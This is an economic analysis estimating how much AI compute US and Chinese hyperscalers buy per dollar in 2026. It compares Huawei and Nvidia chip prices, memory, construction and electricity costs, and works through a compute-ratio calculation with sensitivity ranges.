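Epoch AI's $20,000 figure now looks too low. Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. That implies an earlier price of about 167,000–208,000 yuan ($25,000–31,000), already above Epoch AI's figure.

Some evidence points to a lower price. AsiaAI.FYI estimated a reported DeepSeek order for 160,000 of these chips at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each, though this may reflect a bulk discount or older prices. The table shows how much the choice of price matters.

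| 950DT price | H100e for $1 billion | B300 advantage per dollar, 8-bit | B300 advantage per dollar, 4-bit | B300 advantage per dollar, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 (DeepSeek order) | 31,600 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| $20,000 (Epoch AI) | 25,300 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| $37,300 (Reuters) | 13,600 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.9 |

At the reported price, the B300 provides almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar instead of the same amount. Reuters based its figure on two sources and described prices quoted to customers in September, so it is the better guide to what a new order costs. It may still overstate what the largest buyers pay, because the increase depended on contract terms.

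### What $1 billion buys

Extending the calculation to the other chips with a known price gives the following.

| Chip and price | Number of chips | H100e | Total bandwidth (thousand terabytes a second) | B300 advantage in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 25,000 | 63,200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 910C at $16,400 | 61,000 | 46,400 | 195 | 1.4 |
| 950PR at $11,900 | 83,900 | 42,400 | 134 | 1.5 |
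| 950DT at $20,000 | 50,000 | 25,300 | 200 | 2.5 |
| H200 at $65,200 | 15,300 | 15,300 | 74 | 4.1 |
| 950DT at $37,300 | 26,800 | 13,600 | 107 | 4.7 |
| H20 at $20,000 | 50,000 | 7,500 | 200 | 8.4 |

The 910C and 950PR come out surprisingly well, but both have limitations. The 910C needs imported memory that Huawei stockpiled before the export controls, so Huawei can't keep making it in large numbers. The 950PR is cheap because it probably uses slower memory than HBM. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage of inference in which the chip processes a user's request before answering. This stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. Epoch AI considers Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper card with the same 4-bit speed and bandwidth, a closer match for the 950PR than the B300.

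All these prices cover only the chip and its memory, and whole servers cost far more. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million a server, five to six times the US price. That implies a US price of $570,000–680,000 a server, or $71,000–85,000 a chip if each server holds the usual eight.

At those prices, $1 billion buys 30,000–36,000 H100e, about half the figure in the table. Using complete-server prices for the US and bare-card prices for China would therefore wrongly remove most of the US advantage. The rack in the earlier worked example cost much less, about $41,700 a chip including the rest of the server equipment, so the US price is very uncertain.

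### What Chinese buyers pay for foreign chips

The $3.4 million B300 server is the extreme case. At that price, $1 billion buys about 290 servers with a combined 5,900 H100e. The premium has been growing. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price at $2.8 million less than three weeks earlier. Traders deal in small lots, so such sales probably have little effect on the average price a hyperscaler pays, but they show what some buyers will pay when they can't get the chip any other way.

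The H200 is a more relevant case because the US has licensed its sale. It has about 40% of the B300's rated speed, but the university's price was more than 60% above the B300's US price. Per H100e, the H200 cost about $65,200 and the B300 about $15,800. EconoTimes reported that a Chinese quote for an eight-chip H200 server in late October was roughly triple the price a year earlier.

Nvidia routed H200 chips bound for China through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If Nvidia passed on the full tariff, a chip that would otherwise sell for $40,000 would sell for $50,000, and a fixed budget would buy 20% fewer chips. If Nvidia absorbed the tariff, the buyer's price would not change. The price a Chinese company paid already includes whatever part of the tariff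 Nvidia or a reseller passed on, so an analyst who starts from that price shouldn't add 25%.

The H200 has had little effect on Chinese budgets so far because so few have arrived. The US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China, James reports. Six days after Nvidia said it would end the sales, Jensen Huang, who had helped to arrange them, returned as its chief executive on 23 November, but political pressure on the business was growing in both China and the US, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

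Nvidia's weaker chips for the Chinese market have not always been good value either. In 2025, Chinese technology companies showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, priced at about 50,000 yuan ($7,000), according to Oninvest's *Huawei has found a way to compete in the AI race*. They considered it expensive for its performance, and in tests it was slower than the RTX 5090, a consumer card.

### Chips the hyperscalers design themselves

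Google and Amazon can get compute for less than the B300's price suggests because they don't pay Nvidia's profit margin on their own chips. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, has recently been a little over 70%. If that margin applies to the B300, a $40,000 chip costs about $12,000 to make. A company that could get an equally fast chip at that cost would get more than three times as much compute per dollar.

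The real saving is smaller because Google and Amazon pay outside firms to help design and manufacture their chips, and those firms also charge a margin. Google and Amazon also pay their own chip designers and write software that Nvidia would otherwise supply. Much of this work counts as research and development, which capex excludes, so capex makes in-house chips look somewhat cheaper than they are.

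The effect on a company's average depends on how much it spends on these chips. Suppose in-house chips take 40% of a chip budget and deliver twice as much compute per dollar as Nvidia's (both figures are only for illustration):

**0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4**

The company gets 40% more compute than one that buys only from Nvidia. If all the US hyperscalers got the same gain, a 2-to-1 US advantage per dollar would become 2.8 to 1. Using the B300's price for the whole US budget therefore probably understates the gap.

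Alibaba and Baidu can also avoid a supplier's margin by designing their own chips, but they have less to gain. They compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory, and export controls bar Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield, the share of its advanced chips that work, below 50% in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC. At a 50% yield, a company pays for two chips to get one that works, even if it designed the chip itself.

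In-house chips may matter more to Alibaba from 2027. It unveiled the M890's successor, the Zhenwu V900, in September and plans a commercial release in the first quarter of 2027. Until Alibaba discloses what it pays for these chips, the safest assumption is that they deliver about as much compute per dollar as Huawei's. If they deliver more, the Chinese compute total will be too low.

### The rise in memory prices

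Memory became much more expensive in 2026. *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, says memory costs had risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025 as manufacturers shifted production towards AI servers.

The shortage affects Chinese chipmakers most. Because of the US controls on HBM, they increasingly rely on grey-market supplies, which Reuters' sources say usually cost several times what buyers elsewhere pay. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, the price of a 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and the price of a 910C rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20–30% in two months.

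These price increases sharply reduced the compute a Chinese budget buys. At January prices, and with the exchange rate held constant, $1 billion would have bought about 56,500 H100e of either the 950PR or the 910C, only about 10% less than it would have bought in B300s. By September it bought 42,400 H100e of the 950PR or 46,400 of the 910C.

Memory alone probably doesn't explain the 950DT's price. Epoch AI uses $15 a gigabyte as a very conservative price for smuggled HBM. At that rate, the 144 gigabytes in the larger version of the chip would cost $2,160. Even at four times that price, the memory would cost $8,640, less than a quarter of the reported $37,300. Some of the rest must reflect strong demand for a scarce product, although low manufacturing yields also raise the cost.

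Higher prices also make capex growth look more impressive than it is. Alibaba's capex rose 60% in the year to the third quarter, and the company named higher component prices as one cause. If the equipment it bought had become 25% more expensive (an illustrative figure), the real increase would be:

**1.60 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28**

Alibaba would have bought 28% more equipment with 60% more money. The same correction applies to US spending, because servers in both countries need a lot of memory. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia plans to reduce the memory in next year's top chip in response to the shortage, so US buyers may face a mix of higher prices and weaker specifications. A conversion should use prices from when the company bought the chips. For most of 2026, those prices were lower than September's.

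Relief may come from within China. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) reports that the memory maker CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, and plans to expand production in 2027. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip business are testing CXMT's HBM3E. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT, with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, in the first quarter of 2027. That is 2.4 times the 950DT's bandwidth and more than the B300's, but less than half of Rubin's.

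### Averaging a mixed budget

No Chinese hyperscaler can spend its whole budget on the best-value chip in the table. Huawei can't make enough of any one model. ByteDance buys from Huawei, Cambricon and a smaller company, Iluvatar CoreX, which has doubled its deliveries to ByteDance this year to 100,000 chips. Different chips also suit different jobs. Blablová and Rahman noted that ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for inference.

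Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, which is half 950PRs, 29% 910Cs and 21% 950DTs, is a reasonable example of such a mixture. The table prices a batch of 1,000 chips at the September quotes.

| Chip | Number | Cost | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 500 | $6.0 million | 253 |
| 910C | 287 | $4.7 million | 218 |
| 950DT | 213 | $7.9 million | 108 |
| Total | 1,000 | $18.6 million | 579 |

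**579 ÷ $18.6 million × $1 billion = about 31,100 H100e**

B300s provide 63,200 H100e for the same money, so the ratio is 2.0 to 1. The 950DT accounts for 43% of the spending in this mixture but 19% of the compute. Averaging the three chips' H100e per $1 billion, weighted by the number of chips, would give 37,400, which is 20% too high.

Adding foreign chips lowers the average compute per dollar. If a company spent 80% of its budget on the Huawei mixture and 20% on H200s at the university's price, $1 billion would buy about 27,900 H100e and the gap would be 2.3. Other Chinese chips are harder to include because few have public prices, but they make up a large part of the market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* gives Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year as $12 billion and Morgan Stanley's estimate for all Chinese suppliers as about $21 billion.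 If the others deliver 20% less compute per dollar than Huawei, the average for domestic chips falls to about 28,400 H100e and the gap is 2.2.

Huawei's revenue forecast also casts doubt on the prices. The $12 billion forecast works out to $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. That is less than half the average in the example and below even the 950PR's January price. At $8,000, Huawei's chips would provide more rated compute per dollar than B300s. The forecast may be out of date, because it predates the September price increases and relied on orders Huawei already had. Huawei may also sell fewer chips this year than Epoch AI expects, or give its largest customers big discounts. If discounts explain the low figure, the true gap is well below two to one.

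The US average should include Rubin as well as in-house chips. Rubin has about 3.5 times the B300's rated 8-bit speed, so it provides more compute per dollar than the B300 unless Rubin costs more than about $140,000.

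## Adjust for construction and electricity costs

China's cheaper buildings narrow the gap in compute per dollar only slightly, from about 2.0:1 to about 1.9:1. A Chinese company pays roughly 37% less to build each megawatt of data centre, but it needs about two and a half times as many megawatts for the same compute, because Huawei's chips use more power. Cheaper electricity doesn't change how much compute a year's capex buys, since power is a running cost.

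### What an AI data centre costs

Epoch AI models a typical US data centre that has 1 gigawatt (GW) of power for computing equipment and uses only Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 chips each. Owning and running the site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt (MW). To compare one-off purchases with yearly running costs, the model converts each purchase into a yearly charge that covers depreciation and the cost of capital. The charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking and 13% for buildings, which last longer.

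The electricity bill follows from the model's inputs. The equipment draws 71% of its full power on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and power costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour (kWh), or $83.40 a megawatt-hour (MWh):

**1,000 MW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 = $591 million a year**

That is 7% of the total. A building that cost $12.4 million per MW, as estimated below, would add another $1.6 billion a year.

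| Part of the cost | Yearly cost per MW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, networking and minor items | $6.3 million | 74% |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $1.6 million | 19% |
| Electricity | $0.6 million | 7% |

The minor items are maintenance, staff, land, tax and water. The split also depends on how long the servers last. If they lasted only three years, the yearly cost would rise to about $13 billion and electricity's share would fall below 5%.

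Buildings make up more of capex than of yearly cost because the owner pays for them up front and uses them for longer than the computing equipment. On these figures they account for about a third of capex, the same share as in the rack that Carpinelli and colleagues priced. Bank of America puts everything except computing equipment at only about 20% of capex, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The brokerage Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems alone at close to a third, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The calculations below use a third and check the result at a fifth.

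### Construction cost per megawatt

The property firm Cushman & Wakefield publishes construction costs for both countries, but the two figures don't cover the same things. TechNode Global reports that the firm's 2026 guide for Asia gives a cost of $7.1 million per MW for a mid-specification data centre in mainland China, with a range of $5.6–8.6 million. For the US and Canada, CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* gives the firm's range as $8.9–23.3 million. That range is the all-in cost of a new site without chips, including land (about 7% of the total) and money set aside for overruns (about 16%).

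Taking land and contingencies out of the middle of the US range gives a closer match:

**$16.1 million × (1 − 0.07 − 0.16) = $12.4 million per MW**

The Chinese figure also needs adjusting, because modern AI racks need liquid cooling and a mid-specification building probably lacks it. The property firm JLL estimates that liquid cooling adds 10% to the cost, which raises the figure to $7.8 million.

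| Comparison | China (per MW) | US (per MW) | Chinese saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushman & Wakefield, middle of each range as published | $7.1 million | $16.1 million | 56% |
| The same, adjusted | $7.8 million | $12.4 million | 37% |
| Cushman & Wakefield, low end of each range, adjusted | $6.2 million | $6.9 million | 10% |
| ChinaTalk's assumptions | $6 million | $10 million | 40% |

Comparing the published figures directly would overstate the saving by half. The adjusted saving of 37% is still rough because it uses the middle of a range, not an average. If the Chinese figure already includes contingencies, the US figure should keep them too, and the saving rises to 48%. The low-end comparison gives a smaller saving. Hyperscalers may pay less than the middle of the range because much of the AI construction is in Texas, one of the cheapest US markets.

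Other US figures are close to $12.4 million or somewhat higher. The data-centre company DataBank put the average at $10–15 million (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*), and CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* gives $14–16 million for the most demanding builds in mid-2026. US costs have risen quickly, by an average of 21% since late 2024 according to Cushman & Wakefield. CRE Daily reports that the price of switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, rose 60% between December 2021 and early 2026. Chinese builders pay less for labour. They also pay less for power and cooling equipment, which the consultancy McKinsey attributes to the scale of Chinese manufacturing.

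### Why a 37% saving moves the total so little

If both countries used the same chips, a 37% saving on buildings would cut total spending by 12% with buildings at a third of the budget, or by 7% with buildings at a fifth. The 2026 spending ratio of 5.2 to 1 would shrink to the equivalent of 4.6 or 4.8 to 1, respectively.

Chinese companies mostly can't use the same chips, though, and theirs need more power for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system that draws about 600 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 draws 145 kilowatts. At 0.76 H100e for each Huawei chip and 2.5 for each Nvidia chip, the two systems compare as follows:

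**Nvidia: 72 × 2.5 ÷ 0.145 MW = 1,240 H100e per MW**

**Huawei: 384 × 0.76 ÷ 0.6 MW = 490 H100e per MW**

Nvidia's system therefore provides about 2.5 times as much rated compute per megawatt. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the ratio at 2.6, and Tom's Hardware puts it at 2.3, using a lower power figure of 559 kilowatts for Huawei's system. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or about 480 H100e per MW. This is consistent with the specifications, although the estimate partly relies on the chips' rated efficiency.

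A Chinese company therefore pays 63% as much per megawatt but needs 2.55 times as many megawatts:

**0.63 × 2.55 = 1.6**

For each H100e, it spends about 1.6 times as much on buildings as a US company does. That is still less than the difference in chip costs, which the previous section put at 2.0. The overall gap is an average of the two, weighted by their shares of a US budget:

**(0.67 × 2.0) + (0.33 × 1.6) = 1.87**

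If buildings are only a fifth of the budget, the result is 1.92. In the formula for the compute ratio, this adjustment is the US chip share divided by the Chinese chip share, or about 0.93–0.96. At US construction prices, the extra megawatts that Chinese chips need would have widened the gap to about 2.2, so most of China's saving on construction offsets its chips' higher power use.

Lower construction costs in China may not keep the gap from widening with Huawei's newer chips. Epoch AI expects the next building at Horinger, due in early 2028, to use the Ascend 950DT and add 37,000 H100e on 135 MW. That is about 270 H100e per MW, little more than half the 910C's figure. Building costs per H100e would then be about 2.8 times the US level, so including them would widen a 2.0 gap. The building is still under construction, however, and the projection uses 8-bit speeds, which understate the 950DT's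 performance in 4-bit inference.

Nvidia's H200 has the opposite effect. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that an eight-chip H200 server draws about 10.6 kilowatts, including its share of the network's power, which works out to about 760 H100e per megawatt. At that efficiency, a Chinese company pays almost exactly as much per H100e for buildings as a US company does.

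### Electricity prices and power draw

ChinaTalk puts the average industrial electricity price at about 6 cents per kWh in China and 9 cents in the US. Epoch AI's US price, weighted towards states with many data-centre projects, is 8.34 cents. Large sites in both countries often negotiate better terms.

Electricity prices vary so much within China that a data centre's region may affect its power bill more than whether it is in China or the US. Particle's *Cheap Power From China's Expanding Grid Recasts the AI Race* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some Chinese data centres pay less than half the US rate, which would be about 4 cents per kWh. Power-rich regions such as Inner Mongolia can offer low prices, and local subsidies can lower them further. Big eastern cities are far more expensive. McKinsey models a 100 MW data centre in the Beijing and Shanghai area at roughly $200 per MWh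 of energy used, excluding servers. Utilities account for 55% of that, which implies about 11 cents per kWh, more than the US average.

Multiplying price by power draw gives the yearly electricity bill for one H100e of installed compute. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for average load and overheads in both countries.

| Location and price | Yearly electricity per H100e |
|---|---|
| US, 8.34 cents | $480 |
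| China, 11 cents (implied for Beijing and Shanghai) | $1,600 |
| China, 6 cents (industrial average) | $870 |
| China, 4.2 cents (half the US price) | $610 |
| China, 3 cents (average halved by a subsidy, for illustration) | $440 |

At the average Chinese price, a company running 910Cs pays about 80% more for power per unit of compute than a US company running GB200s. The two would pay the same if the Chinese price were about 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. McKinsey likewise warns that less efficient chips can reverse China's cost advantage, although it found China the cheapest of five countries when it compared the buildings alone.

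The electricity price has little effect on either side's total. If electricity is 7% of the US yearly cost and all other costs differ by the factor of 1.87 calculated above, the overall gap would be 1.80 at a Chinese price of 3 cents and 1.97 at 11 cents. That range is narrower than the uncertainty about the price of a single Huawei chip.

Electricity costs belong in this lifetime comparison, not in the capex calculation, because cheaper power doesn't let a company buy more chips with the same capex. It helps later, by leaving more cash for the next year's purchases and making it worthwhile to keep older chips running. But equipment that generates or delivers power is capex, so a US company that buys gas turbines because a grid connection would take too long is paying for some of its power through capex. Bernstein puts generators and turbines at about 6% of a data centre's capital cost and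 transformers at about 5%.

### ChinaTalk's one-dollar model

ChinaTalk combined these costs by pricing the same 400 MW data centre in both countries, including three years of operation. It chose 400 MW to match Fairwater 1, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. It subtracted the power needed for overheads and ordinary servers, which left 312 MW for AI systems, and assumed as many systems as that power could run. It priced two versions of the Chinese centre, one with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and one with Nvidia's H200.

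| | US, GB200 | China, CloudMatrix 384 | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| AI hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Usable compute (PFLOPS) | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
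| PFLOPS per $1 million | 24 | 18 | 14 |

The US centre delivers about 30% more compute per dollar than the Chinese centre with Huawei chips. With H200s, the Chinese centre comes within 10% of the US centre's total compute, but it costs $6 billion more, so it delivers about 43% less per dollar. ChinaTalk's own figures therefore don't support its conclusion that the H200 would bring China to a similar level per dollar.

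Construction and hardware account for nearly all the difference in cost. The electricity saving, about $240 million over three years, is roughly 2% of the US total. Water costs only about $40,000 in the US and half that in China.

"Usable compute" is the most questionable part of the model. ChinaTalk multiplied each system's memory bandwidth by 200, assuming that a large training job does 200 operations for every byte the chip reads. The model therefore effectively compares memory bandwidth, which favours Huawei's system. In rated compute, the US centre would hold about 388,000 H100e and the Huawei version about 152,000, which raises the US advantage in compute per dollar from 1.3 times to 1.7 times.

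The model also understates how close the H200 is to full speed. ChinaTalk calculates that the chip needs 417 operations per byte to reach full speed in 16-bit work, which matches the doubled rating that assumes sparsity. At the ordinary 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the threshold is 206 (989 / 4.8), so the H200 is almost at full speed in the model, while the GB200 is at only about two-thirds. A job that needs more arithmetic per byte would increase the US lead over both Chinese versions.

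Hardware prices matter even more, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. It estimates that a US data centre costs about $26 billion per GW, but one reader objected that Nvidia's chief executive usually quotes $40–60 billion. Epoch AI's model implies up to $3.8 million a rack including networking, compared with ChinaTalk's $2.6 million. At $3.8 million, the US advantage in usable compute per dollar would fall to about 4%. That comparison would be unfair to the US, though, because ChinaTalk also leaves networking between systems out of its Huawei estimate.

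The model also simplifies by charging the full cost of the building to three years of use, although the building will outlast several generations of chips. Counting only three of Epoch AI's yearly charges, or 39% of the construction cost, raises the US advantage slightly, from 1.30 to 1.34.

Finally, the model assumes that a Chinese company can get the chips. Filling the Huawei version would take almost 200,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is more than a fifth of the about 907,000 that Huawei had sold to all customers by the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

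### What a delay costs

A data centre earns nothing until it opens, so faster construction could be worth more than cheaper construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100 MW AI data centre over twelve years. For a US site, they estimate that a one-year delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's value of roughly $10 billion, and a three-month delay costs about $178 million.

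The losses from delay may look small for a site that earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens. They are limited because a delay postpones most of the revenue instead of destroying it, and because the chips, the most expensive part, usually arrive near the end of construction. Even so, a year's delay costs more than doubling the US electricity price ($441 million in the model) and more than China's whole construction saving on a site this size (about $460 million on the adjusted figures above).

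China was not among the ten countries in the model, and the evidence that it builds AI data centres faster is mixed. According to Paoli, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that a US project takes about three years from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer, and that China "can build a hospital in a weekend". Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical US time at 24 months from approval to running chips, and the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 months. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

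Horinger was no faster. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch AI finds that buildings there took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. A similar building at another Huawei campus, in Wuhu, took an estimated 550 days. Waiting for chips may account for some of that time.

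China's clearer advantage is its power system. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the US in 2025, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). *Powering China's data centres* (Flowers and Thompson) reports that buyers in mid-2025 waited 48 weeks for a transformer in China and an average of 143 weeks in the US, and that onshore wind farms took two years to develop in China and five in the US. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare generating capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centres will need (Fortune, 2026).

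Morgan Stanley estimated that US data centres would be 44 GW short of power between 2025 and 2028, according to The Daily Star. Many companies avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that this can save a year or more, but the power costs more and large turbines now take two to three years or longer to arrive. Satellite tracking described in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* shows that many of these gas projects are still at an early stage.

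Spare power in China is not always where the data centres are. Most data centres are in or near big eastern cities, where supply is tight and local authorities have restricted new ones, according to Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?*. Provinces largely manage their own grids, which makes it harder to move electricity east. In the west, local governments have competed to build data centres, many of which now sit idle, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

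China also gains less from fast construction while chips are its main constraint. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Opening a building six months early helps little if there are no chips to fill it. For US companies, a lack of power can delay the use of chips they have already bought.

Delays change when compute becomes available, but not what a company spends or how many chips it buys, so they don't belong in the price correction. If 10% of the chips a US company buys in a year wait six months for power, the company loses 5% of the output that year's purchases would have provided in their first year. This reduces the compute added in the year but leaves the eventual stock unchanged.

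### Why gigawatts flatter China

Many comparisons use data-centre capacity in gigawatts instead of chips and prices. McKinsey gives 36 GW for the US and 20 GW for China in 2025, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. The research firm Rystad Energy puts the US share of world capacity at 42%, twice China's, according to Axios (2026). Both ratios are far below any estimate of the spending ratio.

A gigawatt measures how much electricity a site can use, and an inefficient chip uses more of it to do the same work. If all the capacity McKinsey counted held GB200s in the US and 910Cs in China, the ratio in rated compute would be:

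**1.8 × 2.55 = 4.6**

That figure is only an illustration, because most data centres also hold ordinary servers. One zone at Horinger has so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye excluded it from their estimate of the site's AI capacity. Definitions also vary widely. Cushman & Wakefield counts 4.7 GW of operating data centres in mainland China, less than a quarter of McKinsey's total.

Counting only AI chips removes the ordinary servers but not the difference in efficiency. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's AI future, uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners to put China's share of world AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. The two shares imply how much more compute the rest of the world gets from each gigawatt:

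**(95 ÷ 88.5) ÷ (5 ÷ 11.5) = 2.5**

This matches the gap between the two companies' systems. China's AI compute therefore looks about two and a half times as large relative to everyone else's when measured in gigawatts as it does when measured in H100e.

Forecasts need the same correction. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) projects that the US will keep a substantial lead in installed capacity through 2030. The resulting US lead in compute would depend on the efficiency of the chips each country installs by then. The 2.5 figure is for GB200s and 910Cs, and Horinger's planned switch to the 950DT would increase it.

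## Run the full calculation for 2026

Under central assumptions, the largest US companies are adding about 11 times as much rated compute in 2026 as the largest Chinese ones, which is roughly twice the ratio of their spending. The compute ratio ranges from about 6, with every uncertain input set in China's favour, to about 29, with every one set in the US's favour. These figures assume that all chips on both sides always run at their full rated speed (a utilisation of 1).

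### The two bounds

Moody's projects $785 billion of capex for six US companies, and $150 billion is near the middle of its range for China:

**$785 billion ÷ $150 billion = 5.2**

If both sides got the same compute for each dollar, the compute ratio would also be about 5 to 1. For the other bound, suppose that US companies bought only B300s at $40,000 and Chinese companies bought only Ascend 950DTs at the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes. A US dollar would then buy 2.5 times as much compute in H100e, or 3.4 times as much in 4-bit speed:

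**5.2 × 2.5 = 13 (H100e)**

**5.2 × 3.4 = nearly 18 (4-bit speed)**

Both bounds assume that the two sides spend the same share of capex on chips. The upper bound also depends heavily on the price of the 950DT. At the $37,300 that Reuters reported in September, the upper bound would be about 24 in H100e.

### The calculation line by line

| Line | Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
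| 1 | US capex ($ billion) | 785 | 785 | 785 |
| 2 | US share spent on AI chips | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | US H100e per $1 billion of chips | 63,200 | 63,200 | 88,500 |
| 4 | **US rated compute (1 × 2 × 3)** | **19.8 million** | **19.8 million** | **27.8 million** |
| 5 | Chinese capex ($ billion) | 165 | 150 | 101 |
| 6 | Chinese share spent on AI chips, before construction saving | 45% | 40% | 35% |
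| 7 | Extra chip money from cheaper construction | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | Chinese chip money: Huawei / other domestic / foreign | 60 / 40 / 0% | 50 / 40 / 10% | 40 / 30 / 30% |
| 9 | Chinese H100e per $1 billion of chips | 42,300 | 27,000 | 24,500 |
| 10 | **Chinese rated compute (5 × 6 × 1.10 × 9)** | **3.45 million** | **1.78 million** | **0.95 million** |
| 11 | Utilisation, both sides | 1 | 1 | 1 |
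| 12 | **Compute ratio (4 ÷ 10)** | **5.7** | **11.1** | **29.2** |

The low and high cases each assume that every input shifts the ratio in the same direction, so the true ratio is unlikely to be near either end. The high case exceeds the upper bound above because it also changes the assumptions about Chinese spending and the chips US companies buy.

For spending, the low case uses the top of Moody's range for China. The high case uses the $101 billion total from the company-by-company estimate, in which ByteDance spends only 200 billion yuan.

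**Chip share.** The 40% is an assumption. It falls between Nvidia's 30% share of capex at Microsoft and Meta in 2024 and the two-thirds that servers make up in a finished AI installation. If the share is the same for Chinese and US companies, its value changes the totals but not the ratio between them. The low and high cases allow the shares to differ, because Chinese companies disclose little about how much of their capex is for AI.

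**Construction.** China's cheaper buildings leave more of each budget for chips. With the central mix of chips, the 37% saving per megawatt raises the Chinese chip budget by about 12% if buildings are a third of a US budget, and by 7% if they are a fifth. The table uses 10%. Similarly, in ChinaTalk's model of a 400 MW data centre, hardware is 58% of the up-front cost in the US version and 63% in the Huawei version, a relative increase of about 9%.

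**US chips.** The low and central cases treat the whole US chip budget as spent on B300s. The high case also applies the earlier illustration of in-house chips, which raises compute per dollar by 40%.

### The central mix of Chinese chips

| Supplier | Share of chip money | H100e per $1 billion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 50% | 31,100 | 15,550 |
| Other Chinese makers | 40% | 24,900 | 9,950 |
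| Foreign chips, priced as H200s | 10% | 15,300 | 1,530 |
| Total | 100% | | about 27,000 |

Huawei's forecast revenue is $12 billion, out of $21 billion for all Chinese suppliers, so its share of domestic sales is 57%. The calculation assumes that the other makers' chips provide 20% less compute per dollar than Huawei's.

The 10% foreign share is a guess, but it can't be very large. If each of the four Chinese hyperscalers had obtained 10,000 H200s at the price in the university tender, together they would have spent $2.6 billion, or 4% of the central chip budget of $66 billion. The rest of the 10% allows for other Nvidia cards and purchases through resellers.

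The central case may overstate the gap because it uses September's prices for Chinese chips, which were higher than those for most of the year. But it also puts four companies' total at 1.78 million H100e, twice the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce for all its customers in 2026, and other suppliers can make up only part of the difference. Some of the money has probably been spent on things other than chips, or on chips at higher prices, which would put the true ratio above 11.

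### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The last column divides the higher ratio by the lower one.

| Input | Range tested | Compute ratio | Higher ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese capex | $165 billion to $101 billion | 10.1–16.5 | 1.63 |
| Price of Chinese chips | Start of 2026 to September | 7.7–11.1 | 1.45 |
| US in-house chips | None to 40% of chip money | 11.1–15.6 | 1.40 |
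| Chinese share spent on chips | 45% to 35% | 9.9–12.7 | 1.29 |
| Extra chip money from construction | 20% to none | 10.2–12.2 | 1.20 |
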